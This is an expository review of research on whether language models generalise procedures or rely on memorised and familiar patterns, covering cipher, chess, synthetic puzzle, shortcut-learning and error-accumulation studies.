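McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made the comparison fairer by using pairs of tasks that need the same procedure. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx". Of the 25 possible shifts, three are much more common online than the rest: 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers.

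The researchers told the models which shift to undo and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with every uncommon shift. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For one sentence, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

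Other pairs gave similar results:

| First version | Second version | GPT-4, first | GPT-4, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards | Sort them downwards | 82% | 80% |

The formula with 9/5 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as its reverse, while "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common. GPT-4's accuracy differed between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical sorting but not between ascending and descending sorting, so sorting backwards is not hard for it in general.

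The probability of the correct answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of words in an improbable order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output for a given input is in effect looking for the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

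In a cipher, only one sentence fits the input, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But if the model's decoding is uncertain, several sentences remain possible, and the second factor makes the more common ones more likely.

McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them. They asked the models to answer directly, although they knew that writing out intermediate steps often improves the answers.

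### A reasoning model on the same tasks

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it many of the same tasks and found that the differences in accuracy between common and rare versions mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at joining first letters and 99.9% at joining second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%.

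Scores this close to 100% could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. When the correct sentence was improbable, it also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of 12. For acronyms and ciphers, it wrote far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even where its accuracy was the same. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

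The 2023 results describe what GPT-4 could do without working through the steps. A year later, a model from the same company could do most of the rare versions, but familiarity still affected how much work it needed and how often it made mistakes.

### Why a frequency effect does not rule out a rule

A model can apply a general rule and still be more accurate on common cases than on rare ones. Suppose it applies the right rule to every question but makes a mistake 40% of the time, and has also memorised the answers to 80% of the common questions. It would get 92% of the common questions right and 60% of the rare ones, even though the rule works equally well on both.

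Expectations about likely text can also override a rule that is partly working. Suppose a model's decoding of an enciphered word favours "form" over "from" by two to one, but "from" is ten times as common in the training text. Combining the two gives odds of five to one for "from", the wrong word. Without the decoding, the odds would have been ten to one, so the decoding did contribute. People show milder effects of the same kind. For example, most adults know the alphabet but recite it more slowly backwards.

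Finally, rare cases may simply be harder, as the larger numbers in the multiplication test probably were.

Accuracy on rare cases is more informative than the size of the gap between common and rare cases. GPT-4, answering directly, scored 2% on an uncommon cipher, which is good evidence that it had no working rule for that cipher. o1 scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, which is hard to explain unless it had a working rule for them. A gap of zero proves little by itself, since a model may do equally badly on everything, and Razeghi and colleagues call it at most a necessary condition for reasoning.

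### Chess positions at three distances

A more recent study used chess to test newer models. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) avoid the need for the companies' secret training data by using public records of games, which reveal how well known a position is. They made three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions each occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They all come from well-studied openings.
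- Intermediate positions are the result of ten random legal moves by each side from the normal starting position. None of them is in the database, but they still resemble the early part of a game.
- Unfamiliar positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many could hardly arise in a real game.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The chess program Stockfish then measured how much the move had worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns:

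$$\text{loss} = \min(\max(0,\ E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}),\ 1000)$$

Here E is Stockfish's evaluation of the position from the player's side. The best move has a loss of 0, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000. For comparison, the researchers also scored a program that picks legal moves at random and Leela Chess Zero, a strong neural-network chess program.

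All the language models did worst in the unfamiliar positions. The table gives the share of their moves that were legal:

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% |
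| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% |

The models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT rows show results for one notation, and the remaining rows show results for the second. The choice of notation changes the GPT models' overall figures by 4 to 6 points.

When only legal moves are counted, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 centipawns per move in familiar positions, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. In unfamiliar positions, the legal moves of GPT-5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were no better than random ones. When illegal moves are included, all three models did worse than random play in every set of positions, except for GPT-5 in familiar ones. General weakness at chess doesn't explain GPT-5's results, since it solved 96% of a set of checkmate-in-one puzzles, according to *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master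 Distillation* (2026).

### What reasoning changed in chess

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss, counting illegal moves, fell from about 51 centipawns to 12 in familiar chess positions and from about 846 to 299 in unfamiliar ones. Its loss in unfamiliar positions therefore rose from 16 times its loss in familiar ones to 25 times. The model used roughly 17,000 tokens on an unfamiliar position and 3,400 on a familiar one. For every 1,000 tokens, its loss fell by 3.8% in unfamiliar positions and 22.5% in familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

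The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Reasoning raised the share of legal moves in random positions from 35% to 87.6%. The model had almost certainly never trained on those positions, so it must have worked out from the rules which moves were legal, at least in most cases. Reasoning also reduced average loss by far the most in unfamiliar positions. The reduction was larger in familiar positions only when measured as a ratio or per token, and a smaller gain per token is to be expected in unfamiliar positions, since any player who spends longer on harder problems will gain less per minute on them.

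The unfamiliar positions were harder in ways unrelated to novelty. In 54% of them the player to move was in check, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions. A player in check must end the check, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set came in positions with a check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without one, so much of its remaining weakness is a failure to notice or answer a check. Even without checks, every model made illegal moves more often in unfamiliar positions than in intermediate ones. GPT-4o's rate, for instance, was 32.7% in intermediate positions and 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

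Move quality is harder to interpret because the sets differ in difficulty even for a strong player. Leela Chess Zero's average loss ranged from 4 centipawns in one set to 54 in another. The researchers had no human results for these positions. They argue that people would slow down but still follow the rules, and cite an experiment in which novices and experts made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for checks in an unfamiliar notation. That task was much simpler than choosing a move on a crowded random board described in a line of text.

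The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 40% of its answers in unfamiliar positions were cut off at that limit. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves in unfamiliar positions from 72% to 54%. Gemini and Claude were also tested at their lowest reasoning setting, so the study doesn't show how well they would have played with more reasoning.

The study is good evidence that familiarity affects how reliably these models apply the rules of chess. But familiarity, difficulty and the number of checks changed together, so the study cannot show how much of the decline came from familiarity.

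### Small models trained on letter puzzles

Researchers who create the training data themselves can change how far the test questions are from it and hold everything else constant. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. The two main operations were moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each training example combined operations and showed the result of every step.

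The models were always right on combinations from the training data. The researchers then trained them on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01% of the final answers were right, although the written reasoning steps were always correct. The models had continued with the most similar sequence from training. In another test, the researchers trained the models on one order of the two operations and tested them on the reverse. The models got every step wrong but still reached the right answers, because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result. With a third operation for which order does matter, accuracy fell to zero.

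Changes in length had the same effect. Models trained only on four-letter strings never solved a puzzle with three or five letters, and they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Random changes to the wording of the questions also lowered accuracy, but this result is less informative because some of the changes altered the letters or operations themselves, which could remove information needed to solve the puzzle.

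These failures show that writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a procedure it can extend. But little in the training data favoured learning such a procedure. If every string has four letters, "always write four letters" fits the data as well as the intended rule does. Models did better on new lengths when training varied the effective length of the text. About 15 examples of the missing combination in every 100,000 were also enough for the models to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends on similar examples. It could equally mean that the models had already learned the separate operations and only lacked examples showing that they could be combined in that way.

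The paper also offers a theorem, which limits the expected error on test questions:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term on the right is the average error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how far apart the training and test distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. It only limits how large the error can be, so it does not predict that accuracy must fall as Δ grows. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, so the bound no longer excludes any possible error.

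The proof also treats the error on the training examples as a fair sample of the model's overall error, which is wrong for a model that has memorised them. The lookup table for two-digit addition is a counterexample. It makes no mistakes on its 8,000 stored sums, and test sums drawn from all 10,000 pairs come from the same distribution, so Δ is 0. With δ at 5%, the formula puts the table's error below 2%, but the table fails on 20% of all sums. The evidence for the paper's main claim comes from its experiments, not this theorem.

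### Longer problems in synthetic school maths

Ye and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a richer task. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), they trained small models on iGSM, a set of program-generated school maths problems. One problem gives the number of organs of each kind in a manatee and the number of manatees in a salt marsh, mostly in terms of each other, and asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. It also gives an irrelevant number of walruses. The problems have more than 90 trillion possible solution structures, so a model could store only a tiny fraction of them.

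The researchers could also control the number of steps in a solution, and trained the models on shorter problems than those in the test. They concluded that the models had learned by "true generalization" rather than by memorising templates, partly because the models solved problems longer than any in training. The models also usually calculated only the quantities they needed, which the researchers took as a sign of planning.

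Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the experiment with a model of 124 million parameters, trained on problems of up to 15 steps:

| Steps in the problem | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |

The model beat the roughly 15% that always answering "zero" would score, so it generalised to longer problems. But its accuracy fell faster than the extra steps alone would explain, because each step was less reliable beyond the training range. With the same error rate per step as on 15-step problems, it would have solved about 98% of the 23-step ones.

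The new study also weakens the evidence for planning. The training solutions had contained only necessary steps, so the model could have copied this style. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions with unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too. When the researchers changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the answer still included calculations for the original question.

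Correct answers did not always follow from correct steps either. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid solution. Models trained on solutions that belonged to other problems, and so had no correct logic, still answered 82% of problems of familiar length, mainly the short ones, but did little better than always answering "zero" on longer problems. High accuracy within the training range is therefore possible without a valid written procedure. Yet a model trained on solutions that each had only 10% of their words and symbols scrambled did as well as the original model on long problems (60.1% on those with 23 steps), even though none of its written solutions passed the check. Something in the scrambled steps still helped, so an invalid written solution doesn't show that the model has done no useful calculation.

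### Memorisation and generalisation rising together

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), Xie and colleagues studied how both abilities change during training. They used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that exactly one of them is a knight, then Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. If Ben instead says that both of them are knights, the answer is reversed. A model that has only memorised the first puzzle is likely to get the second wrong.

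Fine-tuning models on such puzzles made them memorise more of the training puzzles and also get better at new ones. A model that fails on altered versions of familiar puzzles may therefore still have learned something general. A better score on new puzzles also doesn't mean that the model has stopped relying on memorised ones.

A small chess model shows how narrow such generalisation can be. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model on 13.3 million puzzle positions, each paired with the best move. In new checkmate puzzles, the model found a correct move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, which is more than 100 times larger and was trained on a wide range of chess text and games, scored 27.9%. A version of the small model trained on 54,681 positions from ordinary computer games got 2.2% right, and 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang attributes the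 high puzzle scores to pattern-matching, but the puzzles were not in the training data, so the model did generalise to new puzzles of a familiar type. The gap between the two versions is harder to interpret, because the puzzle version had about 240 times as many positions to learn from.

### How far small models speak for large ones

Experiments with small models can establish that a change in the training data caused a change in accuracy, which studies of commercial models rarely can. But small models are also trained on much narrower data. Results from a network trained only on four-letter strings may not apply to one trained on text of every length, with many examples of how people extend a procedure to new cases.

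To test whether their results held for larger models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on their letter puzzles, and accuracy fell in similar ways. This shows that larger models can also learn a new skill too narrowly from artificial data, but it is weaker evidence about skills they have learned from a great variety of text. Ye and colleagues note that their small models made mistakes similar to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This suggests that their findings may also apply to larger models, although similar mistakes can have different causes.

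The exact numbers may not hold for other models, because one change in training method between GPT-4 and o1 removed most of the differences in accuracy between common and rare tasks. The small-model studies are better evidence of what can happen. The iGSM models show that a network of this type can learn to solve problems longer than those it trained on. The letter puzzles show that such a network can also write plausible steps without being able to extend them. Neither result shows how often a commercial model will fail.

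### Tracing answers back to training documents

Larger models can be studied more directly by asking which training documents contributed to an answer. Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires retraining the model, but influence functions estimate the effect of a document from a single trained model. For a training document x, the estimate is

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

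Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its error in predicting the document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The last factor describes how the parameters would need to change to alter the model's error on the document. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. The first factor converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the answer's log-probability. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

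*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation. To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random documents.

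Factual answers depended on specific documents. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Missing data does not fully explain this result. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found results of individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents had little influence.

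Documents that explain a method had more influence on the mathematical answers. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model's answer included some that gave the formula or a program for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This mostly didn't happen with factual questions, or with control questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning. On average, each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, so the model drew on many documents instead of copying a few.

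This result is what we would expect if the models had learned a procedure from examples and explanations. A model can depend on its training data and still have learned a rule, just as people learn formulas from textbooks. But the procedures were for the same kind of problem as the questions, so the result doesn't show that the models could work out a method that wasn't in their training documents.

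The method has other limits. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, so the most influential ones may be missing. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the models retrieve mathematical answers from rare documents outside the sample, because the influential documents they did find were so relevant and the questions involved only simple sums with small numbers. They also left out the effect of fine-tuning and had to simplify the calculation heavily. They chose types of mathematical question that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the models may rely on different documents for problems they find difficult.

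## Shortcuts and the matching of familiar solution steps

A model that has learned a procedure from its training documents may have learned the wrong one, because training rewards the use of any feature that usually goes with the correct answer, even one unrelated to why the answer is correct. Such a shortcut can be a single cue, like the metal token in the X-ray scans. In a problem with many steps, it can be a familiar piece of a solution that the model reuses without following the whole procedure.

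### Word overlap as a cue

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom. It could also get it right by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but it would then wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

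McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this cue works in MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs for training models on the task. The cue gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89%.

Training rewards such a cue strongly. It usually measures a model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gives yes and no equal probability has an average error of 0.69. If it learns only to give yes a probability of 89% when the words overlap, its average error on these pairs is

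$$-0.89 \ln 0.89 - 0.11 \ln 0.11 \approx 0.35$$

The model has halved its error without learning any grammar, and only the exceptions, which make up 11% of cases, push it to learn more. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with another shortcut, answering no whenever only the first sentence contains a negation.

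To find out whether models relied on overlap, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, a test they called HANS. The second sentence always consists of words from the first, but the first implies it in only half of the pairs. Google's BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, it almost always answered yes:

| Overlap | Example where the right answer is no | BERT when yes is right | BERT when no is right |
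|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Consecutive words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every cell. Some of the sentences are tricky for people too. Online workers got 76% right, compared with 97% for linguists. But the workers did equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so they were not using the overlap cue.

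When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% and its MNLI score stayed the same. They then left some sentence types out of the added data to check whether BERT had learned more than the templates. It got every pair with a swapped subject and object right without having trained on any. However, when the added data included only passive sentences where the right answer was no, BERT learned a new shortcut and answered no to every passive sentence, including those where the right answer was yes.

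### Planted cues in newer models

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested whether models that use tools rely on cues. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents that could search for information or run Python code. They added a marker resembling a web index number to factual questions in the training data, where a search is useful. When they later put the same marker on maths problems, the agents made needless searches much more often. The study's measure of extra searches rose by 19.9 on one set of maths problems and by 39.2 on GSM8K.

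The reverse experiment mostly failed. The researchers put code-related markers on the maths problems in training and then on factual questions in the test, but needless use of Python barely changed on one set of questions and rose by at most 3.8 on another. The markers were split just as unevenly between the two kinds of question in both experiments, so a model does not always learn a correlation in its training data. Because the researchers planted the markers, the study can't show how common such cues are in ordinary training data.

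Other studies have looked for cues that nobody planted. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), de Leeuw and colleagues found in 2025 that language models relied on learned associations when doing arithmetic in an unfamiliar system of symbols. Researchers have also tested whether an irrelevant clause in a maths problem, or the order of the answer options, changes a model's response.

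### Multiplication as a graph of steps

In a problem with many steps, a model may know some of them and guess or recall the rest. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied this by drawing each problem as a graph, with a node for every number in the calculation and arrows from the numbers used to work it out. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 gives these steps:

- 7 × 9 = 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6.
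- 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carry gives 34.
- Joining 34 and 3 gives 343.

A sub-graph is one of these numbers together with everything needed to calculate it. The sub-graph for the last digit, for example, also occurs in 7 × 19 and 7 × 29. A model that has trained on it often could write the 3 without being able to do the rest of the multiplication.

Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, the largest being sizes such as three digits by three or four digits by two. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to write out every step. They also kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving, which cost about $50,000 for one version, but the model still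 couldn't solve larger problems.

They found a similar pattern in two other tasks: solving a logic puzzle about the owners of a row of houses, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking any two that are next to each other.

In the multiplication and list tasks, the sub-graphs of correctly answered problems had appeared in the training data much more often than those of wrongly answered ones. The researchers concluded that the model matches pieces of a problem to familiar pieces instead of applying a general method. But this evidence is only a correlation. As with common and rare numbers, the familiar pieces may be easier, for instance because they contain zeros, and higher accuracy on them doesn't rule out a general method. GPT-3's failure on larger problems is better evidence that it had not learned a general way to combine the steps.

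Models can also get part of an answer right with very little calculation. Dziri and colleagues predicted which parts by measuring how much a few input digits X reveal about an output digit Y:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output digit, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The value is 1 if X fully determines the digit and 0 if X gives no information about it. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, and their first digits give a lot of information about its first digit. The models had learned these partial rules, and studies of individual neurons have found similar rules of thumb inside language models.

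The written steps are less clear evidence of memorisation. In four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data in this experiment, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised the products. But there are 810,000 multiplications of this size, so the model is unlikely to have seen most of them often enough to memorise them. It may instead have done part of the calculation without writing it down, which could also explain why the iGSM models still solved long problems after training on scrambled solutions.

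### Networks that skip the intermediate steps

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use one layer for each step of a long calculation unless it writes down intermediate results. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied what transformers learn instead.

One of their tasks is equivalent to following a light switch through a list of instructions, each of which is either "flip" or "leave". The step-by-step method is

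$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

where q is the state of the light, σ is the instruction and δ is the rule for updating the state. A network can skip all the intermediate states by counting the flips at once and checking whether the total is odd.

Liu and colleagues call a method a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of steps. A shortcut in this sense can be completely correct, and they proved that a correct one exists for every process with a fixed, finite number of states. The network first computes the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring instructions, then of each group of four, and so on, so 100 instructions need only seven rounds.

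The researchers trained small transformers on 19 processes of this kind, using random sequences of 100 instructions. For each process, the best of 20 training runs produced a network that was more than 99% accurate on new sequences from the same source. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they had not simply stored the answers.

But accuracy on the light-switch task fell when flips became more or less common than in training. If half the instructions are flips on average, nearly all sequences of 100 contain between 35 and 65 flips. The networks did worse on counts that were rare in training, apparently because they had learned which common counts are odd but no rule that covers all counts. If so, their method was a shortcut in the more usual sense too. The networks also failed on longer sequences.

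A recurrent network, which processes one instruction at a time and carries the state forward, remained perfect in all these tests. A transformer did too, after Liu and colleagues trained it to write down the state after every instruction and to rely mainly on recent text. Written steps had not given GPT-3 this ability in multiplication, possibly because following the switch requires only the last state and the next instruction, while long multiplication requires finding and combining digits from many places.

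### The Illusion of Thinking

GPT-3 and Liu's small networks were not reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several at Apple, using four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
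| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

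On the easiest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then put a complete solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of pieces. Shojaee and colleagues see this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps, since carrying out a method should take much less work than finding one.

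Claude solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have had little training on them. This explanation would fit how familiarity affects performance on ciphers and chess, but the researchers couldn't check it without access to the training data.

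### Impossible puzzles and output limits

The original experiments by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple were seriously flawed because they counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. If the boat holds only three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these puzzles. Their result for three pairs still stands, because that puzzle has a solution.

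Lawsen also argued that some models ran out of space or chose not to write out thousands of moves. One stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, giving the reason as "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, or 13 at most. But most models failed before nine disks, and Lawsen accepts that they had not reached the limit. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, which a lack of space can't explain.

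Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were too few trials for a precise result. This suggests that the models could give a correct method for puzzles whose moves they could not list. It doesn't show that they worked out the method, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they could have recalled the program.

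In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still failed at around eight disks. They conclude that the model struggles with the puzzle itself, not the length of the output. However, the model still had to make all 255 moves without a mistake, so small errors could still add up. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving back and forth without making progress.

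On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, though a simple pattern solves this puzzle. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles for Gemini had four or five pairs and a boat for three, which have few solutions and no such easy pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is to solve, though more moves do give more chances to make a mistake.

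### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake. It then completes t moves with probability pᵗ. Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each move solves it only about 36% of the time:

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

The table gives the chance of solving puzzles of other sizes:

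| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the chance of success is roughly squared. Once that chance is well below one half, it soon gets close to zero. A model can therefore seem to lose an ability suddenly even though its accuracy on each move has not changed.

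In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues turn this around to find how long a task can be if a model is to finish it with probability s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it can do about 693 steps with the same chance of success, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times as long.

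They also tested whether models fail at long tasks even when no planning is needed. They gave the models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first word, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, was right less than half the time after 15 words. Models that reasoned first could do far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1 could do more than 100 with it and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

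The error rate was not constant, however. Models without reasoning made more mistakes after the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier answers. One mistake by such a model makes the next more likely, so its accuracy falls faster than the simple formula predicts. Reasoning models did not have this problem.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model directs its attention build up over a long text, and that the model makes a mistake once their total crosses a threshold. With c as the length of the task, their formula for accuracy is

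$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here r is a rate of noise, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The difference from a constant error rate is clear if both curves pass through 50% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
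|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In Tower of Hanoi, they gave the disks random labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. They also put a simple method in the prompt. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and it closely followed the formula. Accuracy on multiplication and on the list task from *Faith and Fate* also followed the formula closely. The formula has two adjustable numbers and could probably fit many smoothly falling curves, so the fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism. But the results show that accuracy can collapse when a model has been given the method and can't rely on a stored solution.

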